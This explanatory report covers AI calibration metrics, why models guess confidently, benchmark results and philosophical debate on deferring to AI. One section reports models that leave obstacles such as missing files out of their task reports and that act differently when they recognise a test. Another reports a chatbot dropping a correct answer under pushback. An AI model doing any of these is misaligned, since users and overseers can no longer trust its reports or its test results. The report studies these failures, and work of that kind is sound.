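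The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A system scores 0.5 if its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

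| System | ECE (0 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 98% or 92% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Always 98% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

No single column is enough to compare the systems. The system that always states 80% has a slightly better Brier score than the one that states 98% or 92%, so it is the better choice for a user who takes the numbers literally. A user who knows the systems' records would much prefer the other.

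### What a confident tone adds

Most people never ask a chatbot for a probability and only notice whether it sounds sure. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows what that tone is worth. Let *a* be the share of a system's answers that are right, *r* the share of its right answers that sound sure, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that sound sure. A fraction *ar* of all answers are right and sound sure, and a fraction (1 − *a*)*w* are wrong and sound sure. The chance that a sure-sounding answer is right is therefore

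*ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*).

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 940 will sound sure, and 760 of those will be right. Answers that sound sure are therefore right about 81% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. If the system sounded sure in only 20% of its wrong answers, 800 answers would sound sure, and the same 760 would be right, or 95%.

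| Share of wrong answers that sound sure | Sure-sounding answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 50% | 88% | 29% |
| 20% | 95% | 20% |

The right answers sound equally sure in every row, so a user can't judge the value of a confident tone by remembering how assured the system was when it was right. That value depends on how often wrong answers sound sure, and those are the answers users are least likely to have identified. Hedges can also be more informative than assurance. When 90% of wrong answers sound sure, a sure tone raises the chance that an answer is right by one percentage point and a hedge lowers it by 13, although only 6% of answers are hedged.

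The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. When an answer sounds sure, the odds that it is right are the earlier odds multiplied by *r*/*w*. At 80% accuracy, the odds start at 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.95/0.90 gives about 4.2 to 1, and multiplying by 0.95/0.20 gives 19 to 1.

How far to trust a confident answer also depends on how often the system is right overall. Suppose a system is right on only 30% of a set of difficult questions, and sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Its sure-sounding answers are then right 67% of the time. If it were right on 80% of questions and sounded sure at the same rates, that figure would be 95%.

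A tester needs enough wrong answers to estimate how often the system sounds sure when it is wrong. The bookkeeper who found three errors in 50 answers about deductible expenses has only three. Even if the system sounded sure all three times, the true share of its wrong answers that sound sure could be as low as 37%, just as a short run of correct answers can't rule out a sizeable error rate.

### Why models guess confidently

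In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute confident falsehoods to how developers train and grade models. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

#### Errors from the training text

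Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them.

Any language model can be tested on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones by counting a statement as true when the model assigns it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would have to give them little probability, so it would also do well on this test. A model that does badly must therefore generate errors. Its rate of generating errors is at least twice its rate of misclassifying statements, apart from two correction terms that are often small.

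A model can learn to recognise misspelt words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that the error rate on arbitrary facts like these is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

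In that earlier paper, calibration means that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs. It doesn't concern a number that the model states about its own answer. The paper's title sounds paradoxical because calibration is supposed to be a virtue, but a model can match the frequencies of text very well and still write a false date without hedging, since people who write about birthdays rarely hedge.

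The proof also doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is very limited as a language model.

#### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess confidently after this training because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average (0.1 points) than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing a falsehood.

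Students also have an incentive to bluff on exams, but outside school they learn from embarrassment not to. The paper describes models as always being in "test-taking" mode.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model, in the instructions for each question, to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

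*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering therefore beats "I don't know" exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

Suppose a system is certain to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a 30% chance of answering each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it will get, on average, 12 right and 28 wrong.

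| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Score if it guesses on the 40 | Score if it answers "I don't know" on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −12 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −180 | 60 |

Ordinary grading ranks the guesser higher, although more than a quarter of its answers are false. This gives developers who want to top the rankings a reason to build systems that guess, and those systems' confident answers are less reliable than they could be.

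Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, because they expect a few specialised hallucination tests to have little influence when many others reward guessing. They also expect models with web search to keep guessing, since these benchmarks still reward a guess when a search finds nothing useful. Testers could compare a model's accuracy and error rate at several confidence targets to see whether it answers only when it is likely enough to be right. The paper calls this behavioural calibration, and testing for it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

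The argument about incentives is convincing, but a penalty can only help a system act on differences it can detect. If nothing inside the system distinguished the 60 known answers from the 40 guesses, a harsh penalty would lead it to answer either everything or nothing. Scoring every error equally is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because some errors matter far more than others.

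There is some evidence that later training can make a model's confidence less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. Its internal probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that score well. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, cites later studies in which calibration also got worse after reinforcement learning.

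### How well models state their confidence

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises work from 2024 in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. It also cites a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which a model's internal probabilities were a better guide to whether its answers were right than the confidence users took from its ordinary explanations.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* gives a reason to expect that a model's stated confidence will be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence is generated text, and models learn how people express certainty without learning how often such statements are true. This is a good reason to test stated confidence, but not to dismiss it, because several recent models state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong.

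#### Harder questions, more overconfidence

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that were already fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers committed to their main analyses in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

That average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. The models were overconfident when solving logic puzzles from law school admission tests and when judging whether a given answer was a hallucination. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. People show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder.

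Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by writing questions about life expectancy. Given a person's sex and the age they have reached, a model guesses their age at death and estimates the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true chance. For the one-year range, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

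Models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on these questions than ordinary chat models, though about equally accurate. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models. The reasoning models' stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and 54.2% of their guesses were right. The chat models' stated confidence averaged 66.5%, but only 52.8% of their guesses were right.

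A user should expect the model to be most overconfident on the questions that are hardest for it, which may include the ones the user most wants help with.

#### Differences between models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. There were 50 questions each on physical scenes, precise arithmetic, exact words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each question had four options, so someone who picked at random and stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

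| System or person | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guess at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The best models matched a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, because they were so sure of their wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score even though it was among Google's newest models in the study, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

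Claude Opus 4.6 stated probabilities across the whole range, and its answers were right more often when the probability was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly stated either about 25% or something between 80% and 100%. A user who saw only a high number from each could reasonably have believed Opus but should have doubted Flash-Lite.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration are different things, partly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That example is weak, since its Brier score equals Opus 4.6's to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards more than calibration. Opus 4.6 shared the best score despite being underconfident on all four kinds of question.

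#### Forecasts about unsolved mathematics

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a much stronger system on much harder problems. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The system gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks attempting them. The researchers dropped eight problems that had already been solved and five that were badly stated.

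The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. Nine new results in a specialist field is impressive, but the model's stated probabilities implied it would solve about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

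The model stated an average 61.7% chance of success but succeeded on 10.3% of problems. It was overconfident in every band, so the ECE of 0.513 almost equals the gap between these two figures. The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating the true success rate of 10.3% each time would have scored about 0.09.

Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so the model gave a solved problem a higher chance of success than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. By Bayes' rule, a high rating multiplied the odds of success by about 2.7, but those odds started at roughly 1 to 9, so about three-quarters of the highly rated problems remained unsolved. A mathematician could sensibly use the ratings to decide which problem to try next, but not to predict that the model would solve it.

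The model often gave high ratings to problems where it had found a real structure to exploit, and this led to several of the proofs. In other cases, it rated a problem highly because it had a plausible way to reduce it to a simpler one, but then could not solve the simpler problem. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which used related methods. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any it rated below 50%. Most importantly, it made these forecasts before starting work on the problems. A system may be much better at judging an answer it has already worked out, particularly if it can check a proof by computer.

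### Knowing when not to answer

A system can also show doubt by declining to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with questions on business, law, health, software and other subjects. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining counts as zero. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalty for wrong answers when the target is 50%.

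Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, so its net score implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. This is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that were false. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which, combined with its net score, implies that the system was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%.

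| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | About 59% |
| Wrong | About 22% | About 5% |
| Partly right or declined | About 10% | About 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Score if each error cost 3 points | About 2 | About 45 |

Ignoring partial answers, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 93% of the time when it gave an answer, and Fable 5.1 about 76%. Fable 5.1 would win on accuracy across all questions, but Gemini 4 Carbon wins by a wide margin with a three-point penalty for each error. The developers might have tuned the systems differently for that penalty, but the comparison supports Kalai and colleagues' complaint that grading on accuracy alone favours the system that guesses more.

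On these questions, the fact that Gemini 4 Carbon answered at all was useful evidence that its answer was right. The questions are hard, so both systems will be wrong less often on everyday ones. The index doesn't record how sure the answers sounded, so some of Fable 5.1's errors may have come with a warning.

A low hallucination rate is not enough to make a system useful, because a system can reach one by declining almost every question it would get wrong, however few it gets right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the October version, at 4%, but it placed outside the top three on net score, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. In an earlier listing, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

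The best net score in that earlier listing was 44, so the leading systems have improved. Changes to the test may explain part of the rise, because Fable 5.1's score went from 43 to 46 between the two listings.

### Falling error rates

Errors in ordinary use have also become rarer. According to OpenAI figures reported by Aigazine, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to Signal and Syntax's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026).

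When a system makes fewer errors, its confident answers are more trustworthy, even if it sounds equally sure of everything. But an answer usually contains many claims, so a larger share of answers than of claims can contain an error. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

Rare errors also make it harder to test whether confidence is informative. If 0.8% of claims are wrong, a tester has to check about 2,500 claims to find 20 errors, and has only those 20 for estimating how often the system sounds sure when it is wrong.

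### Leaving out what went wrong

AI systems increasingly carry out tasks and then report on what they did. Such a report can sound more certain than it should because it leaves out a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls a test of this kind "Blocker Deception".

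The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

A report can mislead a user even when every sentence in it is true, if the system leaves out a problem it ran into. Suppose a system summarises a company's sales from 11 monthly files because the twelfth is missing, and doesn't mention the gap. The summary contains no doubtful claim or hedge that would prompt a reader to check it. Tests that ask for a probability with each answer would miss this, so testers also need to give the system tasks with known obstacles and count how often it reports them.

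Such tests can mislead, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and argues that similar scores may therefore hide worse behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

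## Weighing the system's answer against your own judgement

Suppose testers have shown that an AI system is right more often than you are on some kind of question. Its answer may still contradict your own opinion. Philosophers who write about experts disagree about what you should do with that opinion. Some hold that you should set it aside and believe the expert, while others would have you weigh it together with what the expert tells you.

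### Preemption

In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski defended setting your own reasons aside in favour of an epistemic authority's belief. An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone in a much better position than you to find the truth about a subject. Jäger reports in *Epistemic Authority* (2022) that, for Zagzebski, the authority's belief is a reason for you to believe the same thing, and that it replaces your other reasons "and is not simply added to them". Philosophers call this preemption. The gap between you and the authority has to be substantial, so Jäger would not normally count a person who is right 80% of the time as an authority for one who is right 78% of the time.

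Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed. On Zagzebski's view, he did not have to forget his calculations, but he should have stopped basing his belief on them. He certainly should not have averaged the two altitudes and flown at 7,500 feet.

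Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who had used it to explain political authority. Her main argument is that if a source is right more often than you are, you can match its record only by following it every time. If you sometimes side with yourself instead, you will do as well as the source in the cases where you follow it and worse in the others.

### A worked example

Suppose you and an AI system each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. You are right 70% of the time and the system is right 90% of the time. Your errors and the system's are independent, so the system is just as likely to be wrong when you are right as when you are wrong.

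| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 630 | 70 |
| You wrong | 270 | 30 |

If you and the system are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, you have given the same answer. So you agree on 660 questions, and the system is right on 630 of them, or about 95%. You disagree on 340, and the system is right on 270 of those, or about 79%.

Following the system every time gives you 900 right answers. Overriding it in a random half of your disagreements corrects 35 of its errors but discards 135 of its right answers, leaving 800. In general, overriding it in a random share *k* of disagreements gives you 900 − 200*k* right answers, so the best *k* is zero. The track-record argument is therefore correct about which answer to choose, unless you can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes.

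The argument is less convincing about how sure to be. Suppose the system gives every answer a probability of 90%. Jäger extends preemption to degrees of belief, arguing that you should adopt the authority's probability as well as its answer. You would then be 90% sure of the system's answer whether or not you had reached it independently. If you weighed both opinions instead, you would be 95% sure of its answer when you agreed and 79% sure when you disagreed. Both policies are calibrated, but weighing both opinions separates right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.090 (lower is better).

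### The total evidence view

Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger reject preemption as a general rule. On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is a weighty reason that you should consider along with your own. Supporters of this view disagree about whether preemption is ever appropriate. Jäger allows it in some circumstances, such as when you are completely clueless and know that the authority is highly reliable. He lists Lackey among those who think it is never appropriate, but her *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes more cautiously that, as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

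#### When the authority agrees with you

Jäger argued in his earlier *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption looks odd when you already believe what the authority believes. You would have to stop relying on a good reason because someone better informed had reached the same conclusion. Dormandy argues that the authority's belief and an independent reason of your own can support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. In the worked example, your agreement raises the chance that the system is right from 90% to 95%.

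Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has probably considered your reason already, so adding it counts it twice. Jäger doubts that this objection can succeed. He thinks that if you believe something for a certain reason and learn that an expert believes it partly for the same reason, you have also learned that the expert finds the reason good, which is new information.

How much your opinion adds depends on how often you and the system make the same mistakes. In every row of the table, your accuracy is 70% and the system's is 90%. Only the number of questions you both get wrong changes.

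| Both wrong, out of 1,000 | System right when you agree | System right when you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 30 (independent errors) | 95% | 79% |
| 75 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 (every error the system makes) | 87.5% | 100% |

In every row, the questions that only the system gets right outnumber those that only you get right by 200, so following it is still the better bet. But if you are both wrong on 75 questions, your opinion adds nothing, and the system's answer is 90% likely to be right whether or not you agree with it. With more overlap than that, your agreement makes the answer less likely to be right. This could happen if you and the system had both learned the subject from the same misleading website. You should therefore form your opinion before you read the system's answer, and ask where that opinion came from before you treat agreement as confirmation.

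Agreement is stronger evidence on questions with many possible answers, because two independent parties who are both wrong will usually give different wrong answers. With four options and evenly spread errors, the system would be right in about 98% of cases where you agree and 75% of cases where you disagree.

#### When you know something the authority doesn't

Authorities can also lack information that a layperson has. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, but you look up at a clear sky and can't see it. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend a version of preemption, agree that you may rely on your eyes. They explain that the astronomer is no longer an authority on this question, because your way of answering it is at least as good. Jäger objects that, on this view, the astronomer would lose this authority even if you looked up and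 saw the comet. He is right that this is odd, but both sides would agree that you should check the sky yourself.

In the worked example, your 70% accuracy may be an average over very different questions. Suppose you have first-hand knowledge on 200 of them and get 95% of those right, but only about 64% of the other 800. If you trust yourself on the 200 and the system on the rest, you will get 910 right, ten more than if you always follow the system. But if you overestimate your knowledge and get only 80% of the 200 right, the same policy will give you 880. Overriding the system helps only where your own accuracy is above 90%, so your feeling of certainty needs testing just as the system's confidence does.

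#### Outrageous advice

A well-known objection to preemption concerns a doctor who has always given sensible advice and one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should obviously refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Critics ask how a patient who has set aside all their own reasons about the pills could justify this.

Grundmann replies that laypeople can still use reasons from outside the authority's field. They may notice that other authorities disagree, that the expert has made a logical mistake, or that the claim has false implications for another subject. *Preemptive Authority* accepts that preemption doesn't let people reject a judgement simply because it is outrageous, and treats this as an advantage because some outrageous expert judgements are true. That seems fair for surprising claims in physics, but it asks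 a lot of the patient with the pills, who has a very good reason to refuse even before consulting a second doctor.

### Lange's rule for AI

Lange applies this debate to AI systems that have proved more reliable than their users in some domain, which he calls artificial epistemic authorities. He sees the appeal of preemption here, since a narrow system doesn't get tired and may improve faster than a human expert. But he argues that three standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

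One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. Because an AI system has a good record and opaque workings, users may assume it has already taken account of everything they know. Lange thinks a human expert's fallibility is easier to detect than an AI system's.

Another objection to preemption is that it can entrench people in irrational communities. Lackey argued that someone raised among extremists will choose extremist authorities and then have no way to correct them. Lange fears that AI systems could have a similar effect less visibly, by shaping what people read. He adds that these systems lack signs of failure such as hesitation and self-doubt.

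Lange also objects that preemption makes people set aside their own reasons and may give them none in return. For example, a doctor may set aside her own reasoning and accept an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features most influenced it.

The worry about uncritical deference applies mainly to users who don't know the error rate. Someone who follows a system because it is wrong one time in ten and she is wrong three times in ten is not treating it as infallible. The claim that AI systems give no sign of uncertainty fits an image classifier better than a current chatbot, since several chatbots state lower confidence when they are wrong. The objection that users who defer lose the reasons for a conclusion is harder to answer, because greater accuracy doesn't make up for that loss. Jäger points out that a good teacher wants pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, not just adopt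 the teacher's conclusion.

Experts who always defer may also lose their skills. In the worked example, if your accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, no better than a coin toss, you would be 90% sure of the system's answer whether or not it matched yours, so you could no longer use your independent judgement to catch its mistakes.

#### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange's own proposal is a form of the total evidence view. A user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of these circumstances:

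- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

A defender of preemption could accept almost all of this. A system is not an authority on questions outside its domain or on which it is known to be biased, so preemption would not apply to them. Grundmann already lets laypeople take account of disagreement among authorities. The rule clearly differs from preemption only in counting the user's own evidence, and in the case of the comet, Constantin and Grundmann reach the same verdict for different reasons.

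In an ordinary disagreement in the worked example, you have no special evidence and no other authority has spoken, so none of Lange's exceptions applies and you defer, as Zagzebski would advise. Lange defines his view as combining the system's output with your own reasons, which should lower your confidence to 79%, but his rule has no step that does this. For choosing an answer, the rule amounts to preemption with a list of exceptions. The list is still useful, because people who have heard that a system beats the experts can easily forget to ask which questions the testers used.

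Unlike preemption, the rule requires you to keep thinking about the problem, because otherwise you can't notice that a system has missed something. Lange uses this to argue for human oversight on grounds of accuracy, without appealing to responsibility or autonomy. But keeping watch takes time, and if you never find a real error, it hasn't made you more accurate.

His exception for a "comparably reliable" authority is rather coarse. If two independent systems are each right 90% of the time and disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right, so it makes sense not to defer. If the system instead disagrees with a human expert who is right 80% of the time, the system has a 69% chance of being right. A person who weighs the two opinions can use that figure without first deciding whether 80% is comparable to 90%.

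If you have evidence that a chatbot lacks, you can often share it and, as Lange suggests, ask for an updated assessment. Adam Elga proposed a similar principle in 2007, that you should believe what an adviser would believe if they also had your evidence. You would have to guess what that is if the adviser were a human expert who wasn't available, but you can ask a chatbot. However, it may change its answer because you objected and not because your evidence was good, as Claude did when Mishra questioned its correct answer about the two circles. Putting the new fact in a fresh question, without revealing which answer you prefer, should reduce this risk.

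Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies. He believes some narrow medical imaging systems come close. For most other systems, the instruction to defer would not apply.

### Letting the system decide for you

Formal accounts of deference use probabilities instead of beliefs. Under a standard principle called Reflection, your probability should match the expert's exactly. If you learn that the expert gives a 70% chance of rain, you should too.

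Reflection, the principle that you should match an expert's probabilities, breaks down when the expert is unsure that it is the expert. Suppose an AI system gives an 80% probability to the claim that its own probabilities are the expert ones, and 20% to the claim that a rival system's are. If you suppose that the first system is the expert, you should be certain that it is. But Reflection requires you to match that system's probability for the claim, which is 80%. You can't do both, so Reflection rules out deferring to a source because the source is unsure of its own expertise.

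*Deference Done Better* (2021), by Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein and colleagues, defines deference in terms of decisions. You defer to a source if you would be at least as happy to let it choose for you, using its probabilities and your values, as to choose using your own probabilities. If this holds for every possible decision, you satisfy a condition called Total Trust, which means that whenever you learn that the source's estimate of some quantity is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t* too.

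Total Trust requires you to move in the expert's direction but doesn't require you to copy the expert's number, so you can trust a modest expert. Dorst and colleagues prove that, for finite sets of possibilities, Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the source to be at least as accurate as you are by every proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. You can also defer on only some questions, by asking which decisions you would hand over.

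The worked example shows how deferring in this sense differs from preemption. Suppose you gain 1 point for acting on a right answer, lose 6 for acting on a wrong one, and score 0 for not acting. Acting then makes sense only if you are more than about 86% sure the answer is right.

| Probabilities you use | When you act | Right and wrong actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your own (70%) | Never | None | 0 |
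| The system's (90%) | Always | 900 right, 100 wrong | 300 |
| Your own, updated on the system's answer | Only when you agree | 630 right, 30 wrong | 450 |

If you had to choose between your own judgement and the system's, letting the system decide would be better. But you would do better still by combining its answer with what you already think. The track-record argument compares only following the system with overriding it, and leaves out giving the same answer as the system with less confidence. The extra 150 points from combining opinions depend on your errors being independent of the system's. If you and the system were both wrong on 75 questions, combining your opinions would score 300, the same as handing over the decision.

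This kind of trust requires the system's probabilities to be good as well as its answers. Suppose the system is still right on 90% of its answers but assigns each one a 99% probability. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error costs 20, it will act every time and lose 1,100 points over the 1,000 questions. You could sensibly accept its answers without letting it decide when to act on them.

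### The cost of overriding a better source

People often make too little use of good advice from an AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that seeing an AI's predictions did not consistently improve professional radiologists' diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also failed to allow for the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

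In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an experiment with 50 doctors and written cases, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that access to a more accurate AI system hardly improved doctors' scores. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only conventional resources. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of that advantage may have come from the researchers' prompts, since doctors who wrote their own may have received worse answers.

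#### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

The gap between doctors and AI has been larger in some later tests. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to diagnose patients. It starts with the patient's complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests it ordered also cost an estimated third to a half as much as those the physicians chose.

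A difference this large is a strong reason to defer. On the emergency cases, a physician who always overrode the system would get about 33 fewer diagnoses right in every 100 than one who always deferred to it, however much the physician's errors and the system's overlap. To justify overriding it in a particular case, the physician would need some reason to think that the case was unusual.

The study compared Microsoft's system with generalists working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases, and that the study did not include them. The results therefore give generalists more reason than specialists to defer to the system.

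Most of the advantage came from the underlying language models. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right, and that Microsoft's coordination added only about four percentage points. The coordination did cut about $3,000 from an estimated cost of $8,400 per case, but it made no significant difference on the emergency cases. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.4% on its own and nearly 69% with Microsoft's system, so a doctor could not assume that any chatbot would do as well as the best one.

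#### What simulated cases can show

Researchers can give doctors and AI systems the same simulated cases and compare their answers with a known diagnosis. The results are good evidence about who reasons better from written information, but weaker evidence about who would do better with a patient in the room, where a doctor can notice things nobody has written down.

The emergency cases also came from a selected group. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, the patients had all been admitted to hospital, and their records included an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Patients who went straight to intensive care were left out. By Lange's standard, a patient who sees a family doctor about vague tiredness would fall outside the validated domain.

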